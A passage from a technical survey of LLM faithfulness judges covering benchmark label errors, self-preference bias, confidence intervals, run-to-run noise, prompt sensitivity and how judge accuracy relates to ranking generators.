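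The models were better at finding suspect labels than at replacing them. By the published percentages, they contradicted 182 labels, and the reviewers upheld 98 of those labels. But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they contradicted were wrong.

Untrained crowdworkers would have made the labels worse. Nahum and colleagues paid three people to label each of 400 items and rejected nearly half the submissions for poor work, but the labels they kept still agreed barely more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa of 0.07).

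Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the nine models tested. GPT-4's area under the ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. PaLM 2 moved from sixth to third. DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on the same four datasets, dropped from 0.84 to 0.80, which moved it from second place to eighth.

### *Verifying the Verifiers*

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) searched a larger collection of 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Eleven come from LLM-AggreFact. The other three add scientific claims (SciFact), claims that take several steps to check (Hover), and material such as financial tables (CoverBench).

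Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) gave a verdict and an explanation for every item. On 40% of the items, at least one model contradicted the label. GPT-4o mini then checked whether the explanations covered every part of the claim, matched the verdicts and used sound reasoning. People reviewed only the 344 items that passed all three checks, a fifth of the collection.

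Two annotators from a team of five authors read each of these items and decided whether the model's explanation was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If neither found anything debatable, they counted the label as wrong when both judged the explanation correct, and the model as wrong when both judged it incorrect. After a second round to catch their own mistakes, they treated all other items as ambiguous.

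| Outcome | Items | Share of the 344 reviewed | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

The document gave incomplete or indirect information in 38% of the ambiguous items. Another 30% had vague wording, 20% depended on outside knowledge, and 10% depended on rounding or precision.

About 16% of the items had a wrong label or no clear answer. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original datasets, because they had filtered the items and balanced the labels. A language model had discarded about 42% of the candidates, mostly statements that can't be checked in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." Nobody systematically reviewed the 1,405 items that the pipeline did not select, so some of those labels may be wrong too.

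Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". The number of unsupported items fell from about 870 to 693, while the number of supported items rose slightly, even though some were removed as ambiguous. In AggreFact-CNN, the number of unsupported items fell from 47 to 21. That small dataset has a lot of weight in LLM-AggreFact's average, so faulty labels could easily produce a lead of a fraction of a point on the leaderboard.

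The original annotators may have overlooked evidence in long documents, as some of the TREC assessors did. But the reviewers read a model's explanation before deciding, which may have swayed them. The pipeline would also have missed labels that were too lenient if all four models were too lenient as well.

### How the ranking moved

Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had flagged items. The table gives macro-F1 for six of the nine remaining models, with ranks in brackets. The last column uses the original labels.

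| Judge | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

Before cleaning, MiniCheck was 0.7 points ahead of o1, and afterwards it was 4.2 points behind. A rough calculation that treats macro-F1 like accuracy suggests that removing the ambiguous items put o1 about a point ahead, and that correcting the wrong labels widened that lead to 4.2 points.

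The choice of datasets matters at least as much as correcting the labels. On the cleaned items from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck still beats o1, 86.7 to 85.4. It falls behind overall because o1 scores higher on CoverBench (81.9 to 60.0) and Hover (84.6 to 76.8). A developer who needs to check simple claims against ordinary prose would have little reason to prefer o1.

Scores on the ambiguous items are lower than chance would produce. o1 got a macro-F1 of 9.4, while tossing a coin would give roughly 40 to 50. Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets follow slightly different rules for such cases. A simpler explanation is how the items were selected. An item could enter this group only if a strong model had contradicted its label, and similar models would tend to contradict it too. FaithBench's scores have the same problem.

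How a judge handles ambiguous items also depends on its prompt. With no examples, o1 accepted 81–87% of the statements in the three largest groups of ambiguous items. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, o1 accepted 53–60%. The examples also raised its score on the cleaned items from 85.4 to 88.7. A judge's score on ambiguous items therefore mostly reflects whether it happens to be as strict as the annotators.

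### Labels that answer a different question

A mismatch between the labels and the judge's instructions can change a ranking of judges more than labelling mistakes do. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels for 900 answers to open-domain questions, which the generators had produced without retrieved passages. Annotators checked whether each answer was factually correct by comparing it with short reference answers and then, if necessary, searching the web. Two annotators both labelled 300 of the answers and disagreed on 29 (a kappa of 0.808). If they were equally careful and their mistakes were independent, each was wrong about 5% of the time.

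Seven judges then used the short reference answers to grade all 900 answers, with one prompt for faithfulness (y_faith) and another for correctness (y_fact). The table shows each judge's kappa with the main annotator, averaged over the three generators.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.57 |
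| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.4 goes from last place to second, although the answers and labels stay the same. Under the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral 7B answers that the annotator considered correct. It was mostly following its instructions, since a reference answer of a few words supports almost nothing that a longer answer adds. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, probably because it applied the faithfulness prompt more loosely. When the labels measure correctness, a judge that applies a faithfulness prompt literally can look much worse than one that applies it loosely.

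An entailment model, which has no prompt to change, flagged 94% of the correct answers. Valjakka and colleagues also checked whether the correctness prompt helped only because it was longer and more structured. With GPT-5-mini, a short version of the correctness prompt worked almost as well, and adding structure to the faithfulness prompt lowered agreement.

Removing the extra details from answers that judges had graded under the faithfulness prompt reduced the share of correct answers wrongly flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%. True additions therefore explain more than half of the false alarms in that test.

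Factual correctness is the target in open-domain question answering, and Valjakka and colleagues don't object to judging faithfulness in RAG. But the same mismatch can occur in a RAG benchmark, as it does in the three SHAM-Bench datasets whose labels record factual correctness.

### Does cleaning with models favour similar models?

Model-assisted cleaning can favour judges that resemble the models that flagged the labels, even if the human reviewers never make a mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and judges A and B each judge 90% of the answers correctly, with independent mistakes. Both agree with 82% of the original labels. Reviewers then check every item on which A contradicts the label, and they correct 90 of the wrong labels. The other 10 remain wrong because A made the same mistake as the annotator. A now scores 91.0% and B scores 89.2%, although they are equally accurate.

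In Nahum and colleagues' study, the corrections could raise but not lower the accuracy of GPT-4 and PaLM 2's combined verdict, because the original label was kept wherever the two agreed with it. By the published percentages, that accuracy rose from 72% to 85%. But the area under the curve rose by similar amounts for models that weren't used to flag labels (0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Llama 3 8B) and for those that were (0.12 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for PaLM 2). The gains therefore don't come only from models agreeing with themselves, though language models may make some of the same mistakes.

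DeBERTa-v3 may also have fallen because it had learned from the faulty labels. Of the texts with corrected labels, 58% were consistent with their passages, but DeBERTa-v3 accepted only 36%. The original test labels had the same bias as its training data, so they made it look better than it was.

That explanation doesn't fit MiniCheck-7B, whose training data came from elsewhere. On the eleven datasets from LLM-AggreFact, cleaning raised the scores of the four models Seo and colleagues used for flagging by 8.1 points on average. The eight other prompted models gained 7.2 points, and MiniCheck gained 5.1. This pattern fits the objection, but the two groups of prompted models differ by only 0.9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 5.4 points, and it and MiniCheck had the highest scores before cleaning. They may have had less room to improve, or they may have shared more of the annotators' mistakes.

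Seo and colleagues sensibly left the models that flagged labels out of the ranking, but this doesn't remove an advantage for similar models. Blind review helps more, and Nahum and colleagues used it, but Seo and colleagues did not.

Blind review still can't correct a label that nobody looks at, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the items on which the models agree with the label. Mixing these with the disputed items also keeps reviewers from assuming that every item is suspect. Neither study did this systematically, although Seo and colleagues report that preliminary experiments suggested few faults among the items they left out.

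The sample has to be fairly large. In the example with judges A and B, A agrees with 820 of the original labels, and 10 of those are wrong. A random sample of 200 of the 820 would contain two or three of the wrong ones. If reviewers found none, up to about 12 of the 820 labels (1.5%) could be wrong, which is enough to account for the whole gap between A and B.

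## Do judges go easy on answers written by their own model?

The model that writes a system's answers often grades them too, because developers tend to build with one provider. If a judge overlooks errors in its own model's answers, the system will seem more faithful than it is. A developer comparing several generators might also choose the judge's own model over a better one.

Researchers call a judge's bias toward its own model's answers self-preference. Jacovi and colleagues report that the three judges on FACTS Grounding rated their own models' responses 3.23% higher on average. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real requests from scientists, GPT-5.6 Sol was both a contestant and one of three judges. It scored its own runs 0.83 points too high, after adjustment for its strictness and for the other judges' scores of those runs. The excess is about twice the gap between first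 and second place.

A judge that gives its own model the best score isn't necessarily biased, because that model may write better, clearer or more cautious answers. Tamber and colleagues had three judges rank generators by how many unfaithful answers each one wrote. Both o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, while Gemini ranked o3-mini narrowly ahead of itself. If Gemini had ranked itself first, it would have looked like favouritism, even though two unrelated judges also ranked it first.

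### Same answers, different judges

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how misleading the obvious comparison can be. They had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. Each figure below is the average share of a comparison that a judge gave to a family's answers, so 0.5 is an even split.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the other families | Other judges' support for this family |
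|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each favour their own family by 0.076 when their support for it is compared with other judges' support for the same family. This comparison controls for differences in answer quality between families. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased (+0.160) and the Yi judge look fair (−0.004), because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

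In symbols, the support that judge j gives family c is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the general strength of family c's answers and γ_jc is any extra support from this particular judge. Both are deviations from an average, so they sum to zero across the four families. For a judge from family f, the two comparisons come to

own family − other families = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

own judge − other judges = 4/3 × γ_ff

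Only the first includes the strength of the answers.

### Eval-Pair Matrix

Selvam and Ghosh applied the same idea to judges of faithfulness. They took 300 questions from GaRAGe and, for each one, had a language model alter one fact in the passages. One question asks how Caitlin Clark's debut in the WNBA, the US women's basketball league, affected attendance in 2024. The original passages report a 48% rise, and the model changed this to 35% in all three passages that mentioned it.

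Each alteration had to pass five checks. The new value had to be the same kind of thing as the old one, and the change had to alter what a faithful answer would say. Every altered passage had to support the new claim and contain no trace of the old value, and the original passages had to contradict the new claim. Of the 300 alterations, 275 passed. One that failed said that 17 of Ethereum's 19 upgrades, rather than two, had moved its price, which would hardly affect an answer about the risks of investing in it.

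GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the questions from the altered passages. GPT, for example, wrote that attendance had risen 35%. The same three models, which were not told about the alterations, judged the answers against the original passages. They gave 2,683 verdicts on 897 answers. The main results cover the 275 questions that passed every check.

For an answer a by generator g, let Y_j,a be 1 if judge j flags the answer and 0 if it passes it. Selvam and Ghosh computed

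Δ_a = Y_g,a − ½ × (the sum of Y_j,a over the two judges other than g)

If Gemini wrote the answer, and Gemini and GPT flag it but Grok doesn't, Δ is 1 − ½, or 0.5. A negative average means judges flag their own model's answers less often than the other judges flag those answers.

The judges' F1 averaged 84.4 on their own model's answers and 83.4 on the others', so the raw comparison shows no leniency. On answers that repeated the planted error, the judge from the model that wrote the answer had recall 0.5 points lower than the other two judges (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). This rules out a large bias towards missing planted errors, but not one of a couple of points.

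The breakdown by generator is less tidy. The difference was −3.8 points for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini, which seemed to be harder on itself than the others were. Selvam and Ghosh call this breakdown exploratory, since they did not correct it for making several comparisons. Each judge's recall suggests a simple explanation for the Gemini result:

| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
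|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Gemini caught more planted errors than the other judges, whoever wrote the answer. It beat their average by 8.5 points on GPT's answers, 4.4 on Grok's and about 6 on its own, so it judged its own answers about as strictly as the others'. By the same calculation, GPT and Grok were each about a point more lenient on their own answers, which could easily be chance. Differences in strictness between judges cancel out in the overall figure of −0.5, because each judge has the same weight among judges of their own answers as among judges of other models' answers.

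### The gap on answers without the planted claim

About 44% of the answers did not repeat the planted claim. Many of these were refusals, and others were irrelevant or reported that the passages disagreed. The matching judge flagged answers in this group 4.3 points less often than the other two judges did (95% interval −6.6 to −2.0). If all these flags were false alarms, the result would mean that judges raise fewer false alarms about their own model.

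However, the judges were told to look for any factual error, while the labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim. GPT-5.4 had assigned these labels, this time with the alterations shown to it. For example, one question asked how recent changes at the SEC, the US securities regulator, had affected the reporting of leases. GPT's answer avoided the planted claim but linked the SEC to a rule that the passages attribute to the accounting standards board. Grok was right to flag the answer, but this counted as a false alarm.

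A human reviewer checked 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error of another kind, in two the answer had repeated the planted claim after all, and one was unclear. The reviewer confirmed no false alarms, but with only 25 cases the true share could be as high as about 12%.

Selvam and Ghosh conclude that the gap comes from the mismatch and is not evidence of leniency. The review does show that false alarms explain little of the gap. But if most of the flags were correct, a judge that raised fewer of them probably missed some real errors, as a lenient judge would. Although the reviewer found no missed errors among 31 unflagged answers, the gap is only about 16 answers in roughly 360, so a sample of 31 could easily contain none of them.

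Excluding the refusals, the off-topic answers and the reports of conflicting passages reduces the gap to zero. This isn't much reassurance, because only about 15 answers without the planted claim remain, and no judge flagged any of them.

The refusals may be a better explanation. Judges flagged about a third of the refusals that avoided the planted claim, so they evidently disagreed about when declining to answer is an error. A model that finds the evidence too thin to answer from may take the same view when it judges, and pass a refusal that other models would flag. It would be applying the same standard in both roles rather than favouring its own answers, but a developer would still see a lower error rate. Over all the answers, the matching judge's flag rate was 2.2 points lower than that of the other two.

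The study is also limited because one person did the human review, and because GPT-5.4, which supplied the labels, served as a generator and a judge too. It included one model per provider, so it can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own model's answers from a preference for answers by any model in its family.

The design also leaves out the errors a judge seems most likely to get wrong, which are its own model's misreadings. A model that misreads a passage when answering may misread it again when judging, but the generators here took the 35% figure from a passage and didn't misread anything to get it. The planted errors were also contradictions, so the test doesn't show whether judges overlook unsupported additions by their own model.

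### Passages that a model wrote itself

*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Fact-Centric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines the related question of whether a model favours its own writing among the passages it retrieves. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B rewrote passages from MS MARCO and Google's Natural Questions dataset, then rated the human and rewritten versions from 1 to 5. When prompted to judge general quality, both models preferred the rewritten passages. But GPT-3.5 rated Llama's versions slightly above its own, so the preference seems to be for machine-written text more than for a model's own text.

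When the models were asked how well each passage answered the question, GPT-3.5's preference almost disappeared. Llama's preference for its own versions over human-written ones shrank from 0.37 to 0.23 points on MS MARCO but grew from 0.24 to 0.56 on Natural Questions. The models also answered questions from two passages, a human-written one with the right answer and one of their own with a wrong answer. They used the human-written passage 67% to 81% of the time.

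In another exception, GPT-3.5 preferred passages that a model had written specifically to answer the question, choosing them 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other. Chen, Jin and colleagues did not ask either model to check an answer for faithfulness, and both models are now old. The results mainly suggest that a judge's stylistic preferences matter less when the instructions focus on facts.

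### Self-preference in open-ended grading

Current models favour their own answers when they grade overall quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The measure of bias is an answer's average rank from the seven other models minus its rank from the model that wrote it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight favoured their own.

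| Judge | Share of rivals it ranked below itself | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Places higher than the other judges put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.99 | 0.32 |

Win rates would be a misleading measure of whether judges favor their own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above those of nearly every rival, but the other judges also ranked them best. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still judged them too generously.

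The figure of 1.22 is slightly inflated, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move the others down. If all eight judges did this equally, each would be moving its own answer up about 1.07 places. Showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names does not prevent it. The judges seem to respond to something in the writing itself. Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear which judge's rankings are closest to expert opinion.

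*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) has human labels for pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related generator, the judge favoured answers from its own family more than human annotators and unrelated judges did. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, which is some reason to expect a weaker effect in judgments of faithfulness, where style should matter less.

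Factual criteria don't entirely remove the problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges gave yes-or-no verdicts that a program could check. In one experiment, they decided whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as it passed failing code by unrelated models. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed the bias. Strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot, which could explain some of the gap, but the ratio was still about 14 among the hardest cases. On simple rules about an answer's format, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges showed a clear bias.

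GPT-5 may have passed its own faulty code because it made the same mistake in judging the code as in writing it, rather than because it favoured its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation with other models. They first measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often preferred that one too. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control.

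The task closest to RAG was a reading-comprehension test with three judges. Two were less likely to choose their own wrong answers than other models'. The third, Llama 4 Scout, chose its own wrong answers 6.5 points more often.

A judge may miss an error in its own model's answer because it rates the writing style highly or because it makes the same mistake, but the difference matters little to someone monitoring a RAG system. A judge from another provider may help with both problems, as may a panel, although Pombal and colleagues found that panels reduce self-preference without removing it. An outside judge also has to be good at finding errors. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, Gemini caught 90.6% of the errors planted in Gemini's answers, compared with 85.8% for Grok and 83.2% for GPT, so a developer using Gemini to write answers would have done best to keep it as the judge.

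## How many examples does it take to tell two judges apart?

A benchmark is a sample of the answers a judge might have to grade. A different sample would have given every judge a slightly different score, and a small lead might have disappeared. For example, on the ContextualJudgeBench split for faithfulness in summaries, Xu and colleagues report 59.2% for o1 and 58.0% for o3-mini. The split has 250 pairs, so o1 got 148 right and o3-mini got 145.

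### The margin of error on one score

If a judge gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score would typically be from the judge's score on an unlimited supply of similar items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For o1 on the summaries, the standard error is √(0.592 × 0.408 / 250), or 3.1 points, so the interval is 59.2% plus or minus 6.1 points. o3-mini's score is well inside that interval. For o1's overall score of 55.3% on all 2,000 pairs, the interval is plus or minus 2.2 points. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

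The uncertainty in balanced accuracy depends most on the size of the smaller class. A judge that catches 40 of AggreFact-CNN's 57 unsupported claims has a recall of 70%, plus or minus 12 points. Its balanced accuracy is therefore uncertain by at least 6 points either way, however many supported claims the dataset contains.

### Comparing judges item by item

o1 and o3-mini graded the same pairs. Pairs that are easy for both judges or hard for both don't help show which judge is better, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends working with the difference between two models' scores on each item. The formula √(SE_A² + SE_B²) for the standard error of the gap instead assumes that the judges graded different items. By that formula, o1's overall lead over o3-mini is 2.7 points, plus or minus 3.1, so it could be chance.

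McNemar's test does this for right-or-wrong results. Suppose two imaginary judges grade 250 items:

| | Judge B right | Judge B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A right | 130 | 18 |
| Judge A wrong | 12 | 90 |

A scores 59.2% and B scores 56.8%. They differ on 30 items, which split 18 to 12 in A's favour. If the judges were equally good, each of those 30 items would be like a coin toss. The probability of at least 18 heads in 30 tosses is 0.18, and counting equally uneven results in B's favour doubles it to a p-value of 0.36. The split would have to be at least 21 to 9 for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

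The 2.4-point gap has a 95% interval of plus or minus 8.6 points when calculated as if the judges had seen different items. Pairing their results by item halves the interval to plus or minus 4.3 points.

On the summaries, o1 leads o3-mini by only three pairs, which can't be significant. Even if o1 got everything right that o3-mini did, plus three more pairs, a split of 3 to 0 has a p-value of 0.25. Over the whole benchmark, o1 leads by about 54 pairs. That lead is significant if the judges split, with one right and the other wrong, on fewer than about 730 of the 2,000 pairs. Two judges with these scores and unrelated mistakes would split on about 990, but two reasoning models from the same company probably share many mistakes, so the overall lead may well be real.

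Valjakka and colleagues used the exact test to compare prompts for GPT-5-mini. Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness gave a p-value below 0.0001 for each of the three generators. Adding further rules to the correctness prompt made no detectable difference. On Llama 3 8B's answers, the p-value was 0.79, which implies that the verdicts differed on 14 of 300 answers, 8 in one direction and 6 in the other.

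A high p-value does not show that two judges are equally good. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested prompting strategies on 400 items, treats such results as "no evidence of effect at n=400". Low p-values can also mislead when there are many comparisons. The twenty judges on ContextualJudgeBench form 190 pairs, so even if all twenty were equally good, about nine pairs could have p-values below 0.05.

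### Several items from one passage

These calculations treat every item as independent, but benchmark builders often write or collect several answers for each passage. ContextualJudgeBench's conciseness split for summaries has 244 pairs on 117 passages. A judge that misreads a passage may get every pair about it wrong, so two pairs on the same passage provide less information than two pairs on different passages.

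If each passage has m items and the judge's results on items from the same passage have a correlation of ρ, the interval widens by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

| Test | Items | Passages | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextualJudgeBench, faithfulness in questions | 250 | 213 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| ContextualJudgeBench, faithfulness in summaries | 250 | 192 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
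| ContextualJudgeBench, conciseness in summaries | 244 | 117 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| FaithBench | 660 | 66 | 1.38 | 1.92 | 2.35 |

The factors are somewhat larger when some passages have many more items than others. The correction is small for ContextualJudgeBench's faithfulness splits, but it could double the width of the interval for FaithBench. With a correlation of 0.3, FaithBench's 660 summaries provide about as much information as 180 independent ones.

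Nobody seems to have published these correlations for faithfulness judges, but Miller measured the widening for models answering questions. The factor was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage; 1.88 on a set of math problems in ten languages; and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. These factors correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 by the formula above.

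The usual remedy is to resample by passage. A program draws passages at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original benchmark. It keeps all of each passage's items together and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Valjakka and colleagues did the equivalent for their agreement statistics by keeping the three generators' answers to each question together.

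The same procedure works for the gap between two judges, and it should replace McNemar's test when many items share a passage. The confidence interval may widen less for a gap than for a single score, because a passage that is equally hard for both judges lowers both scores and leaves the gap unchanged. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

### Running the same judge again

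A judge can also give a different verdict when it sees the same item twice. Developers try to prevent this by setting the model's temperature (how randomly it picks its words) to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature zero on two benchmarks of general answer quality. The table shows how often two runs disagreed about the same comparison.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
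|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – |

The disagreements were concentrated in a few items. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects the cause is rounding differences that arise when cloud servers process requests together, but did not test this. All four judges ran on one company's platform, and disagreement rates could differ for judging faithfulness.

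At a 5% rate, 12 or 13 results would change between two runs on 250 items, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right. If both directions are equally likely, the judge's total would differ by three or more nearly half the time, and o1 leads o3-mini on the summaries by only three pairs. Valjakka and colleagues happened to run GPT-5-mini twice with the same correctness prompt on the same 900 answers. Its errors on Llama 3 8B's answers fell from 36 to 28, a larger change than the two-error difference between that prompt and the longer one. On each of the other two generators' answers, the count changed by one.

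The standard error of a single run already includes run-to-run noise, so there is no need to add it again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's varying answers. Reporting only the spread of a judge's scores over many runs leaves out the variance from the choice of questions, which can be much larger. With a 5% disagreement rate, run-to-run noise would make up about a tenth of the variance in o1's score on the summaries.

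Ayyagari found a similar result for leaderboards of generators. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine gaps between neighbouring generators were too small to be reliable. A perfectly repeatable judge would have left the same number unresolved, because most of the uncertainty came from having only 500 prompts.

Run-to-run noise accounts for more of the uncertainty when two judges are compared item by item, since much of the variation between items cancels out. If judges A and B in the example above each had a 5% disagreement rate, this noise would account for about 40% of the variance in the gap between them. Averaging several runs of each judge would remove most of it. Wang found that variation in the models' answers usually caused most of the noise when models were compared question by question. Miller advises averaging instead of lowering the temperature. A lower temperature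 can change a model's average score and may only turn random variation into fixed errors on particular items.

At higher temperatures the noise is much greater. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, though Yagubyan chose pairs that were hard to separate, and some of the disagreement came from shuffling the order of the answers between trials. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

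### Changing the prompt

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan tested both judges on ten of the questions with a second prompt intended to be equivalent to the first, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. Valjakka and colleagues kept each criterion the same and changed mainly the layout, from a short paragraph to a list of rules with a decision tree. This changed 4.3% of GPT-5-mini's labels for correctness and 9.9% for faithfulness, though some of those changes are probably run-to-run noise.

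Adding items does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt. If a judge's accuracy varies across equally reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error on 2,000 items with one prompt rises from 1.1 points to 2.3, and it would still be 2 with millions of items. Averaging over five prompts lowers it to 1.4 on the same 2,000 items.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored choices such as prompt wording. In one of them, a safety benchmark, prompt wording had almost no effect on the average score, but it affected some judges differently from others. Those differences accounted for 12.4% of the variance, and they can change which judge looks better.

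The number of prompts to test depends on the claim. A developer who has settled on a prompt only needs to know which judge does better with that prompt. Someone who claims that one model is a better judge than another should test both with several prompts.

### Planning the size of a test

The number of items needed depends on the gap, δ, and on d, the share of items on which exactly one of the two judges is right. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level, Miller's sample-size formula comes to approximately

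n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

when each judge grades every item once. Wang offers a rule of thumb for d, based on models answering questions: it is usually close to p × (1 − p). That gives 24% for judges that are right about 60% of the time and 12% for judges that are right about 86% of the time. Nobody has checked the rule on faithfulness judges, so a small pilot would be a safer guide.

| Gap to detect | Same items, d = 12% | Same items, d = 24% | Different items for each judge, 60% accuracy |
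|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,400 | 4,700 | 9,400 each |
| 5 points | 380 | 750 | 1,500 each |
| 10 points | 95 | 190 | 380 each |

These figures assume one item per passage and a fixed prompt. With two items per passage and a correlation of 0.3 between them, a test would need up to 30% more items. Wrong reference labels also increase the number of items needed, because they shrink the measured gap between judges.

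At ContextualJudgeBench's difficulty (d = 24%), a split of 250 pairs is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 9 points between two judges, and all 2,000 pairs are enough to detect a gap of about 3. A developer who labels 250 answers from a company's system, where the judges are right about 86% of the time, could expect to detect a gap of about 6 points.

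## Does a good benchmark score show that a judge can be relied on in use?

A benchmark score mostly measures how often a judge is right about individual answers or pairs of answers. Developers often want to use a judge for other purposes, such as estimating a generator's error rate or deciding which of two generators is more faithful. A judge can grade single answers well and still get these wrong.

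### Single answers and whole systems

Suppose generator A makes a mistake in 10% of its answers and generator B in 14%. Two imaginary judges grade both generators:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on A's / B's answers | 75% / 75% | 95% / 90% |
| False-alarm rate on A's / B's answers | 10% / 10% | 8% / 2% |
| Balanced accuracy over all answers | 82.5% | 93.5% |
| Share of A's answers flagged | 16.5% | 16.7% |
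| Share of B's answers flagged | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Chance of ranking A first, 100 answers from each | 68% | 32% |
| Chance of ranking A first, 1,000 answers from each | 94% | 7% |
| Chance of ranking A first, 10,000 answers from each | over 99% | under 1% |

Judge 2 is much better at grading single answers, but it is more lenient towards B's style and wrongly flags A's faithful answers four times as often as B's. It therefore ranks the generators in the wrong order, and grading more answers makes that ranking look more certain. Judge 1 makes more mistakes, but they don't depend on which generator wrote the answer. Its mistakes shrink the measured gap between the generators from 4 points to 2.6, but with enough answers it still ranks them correctly.

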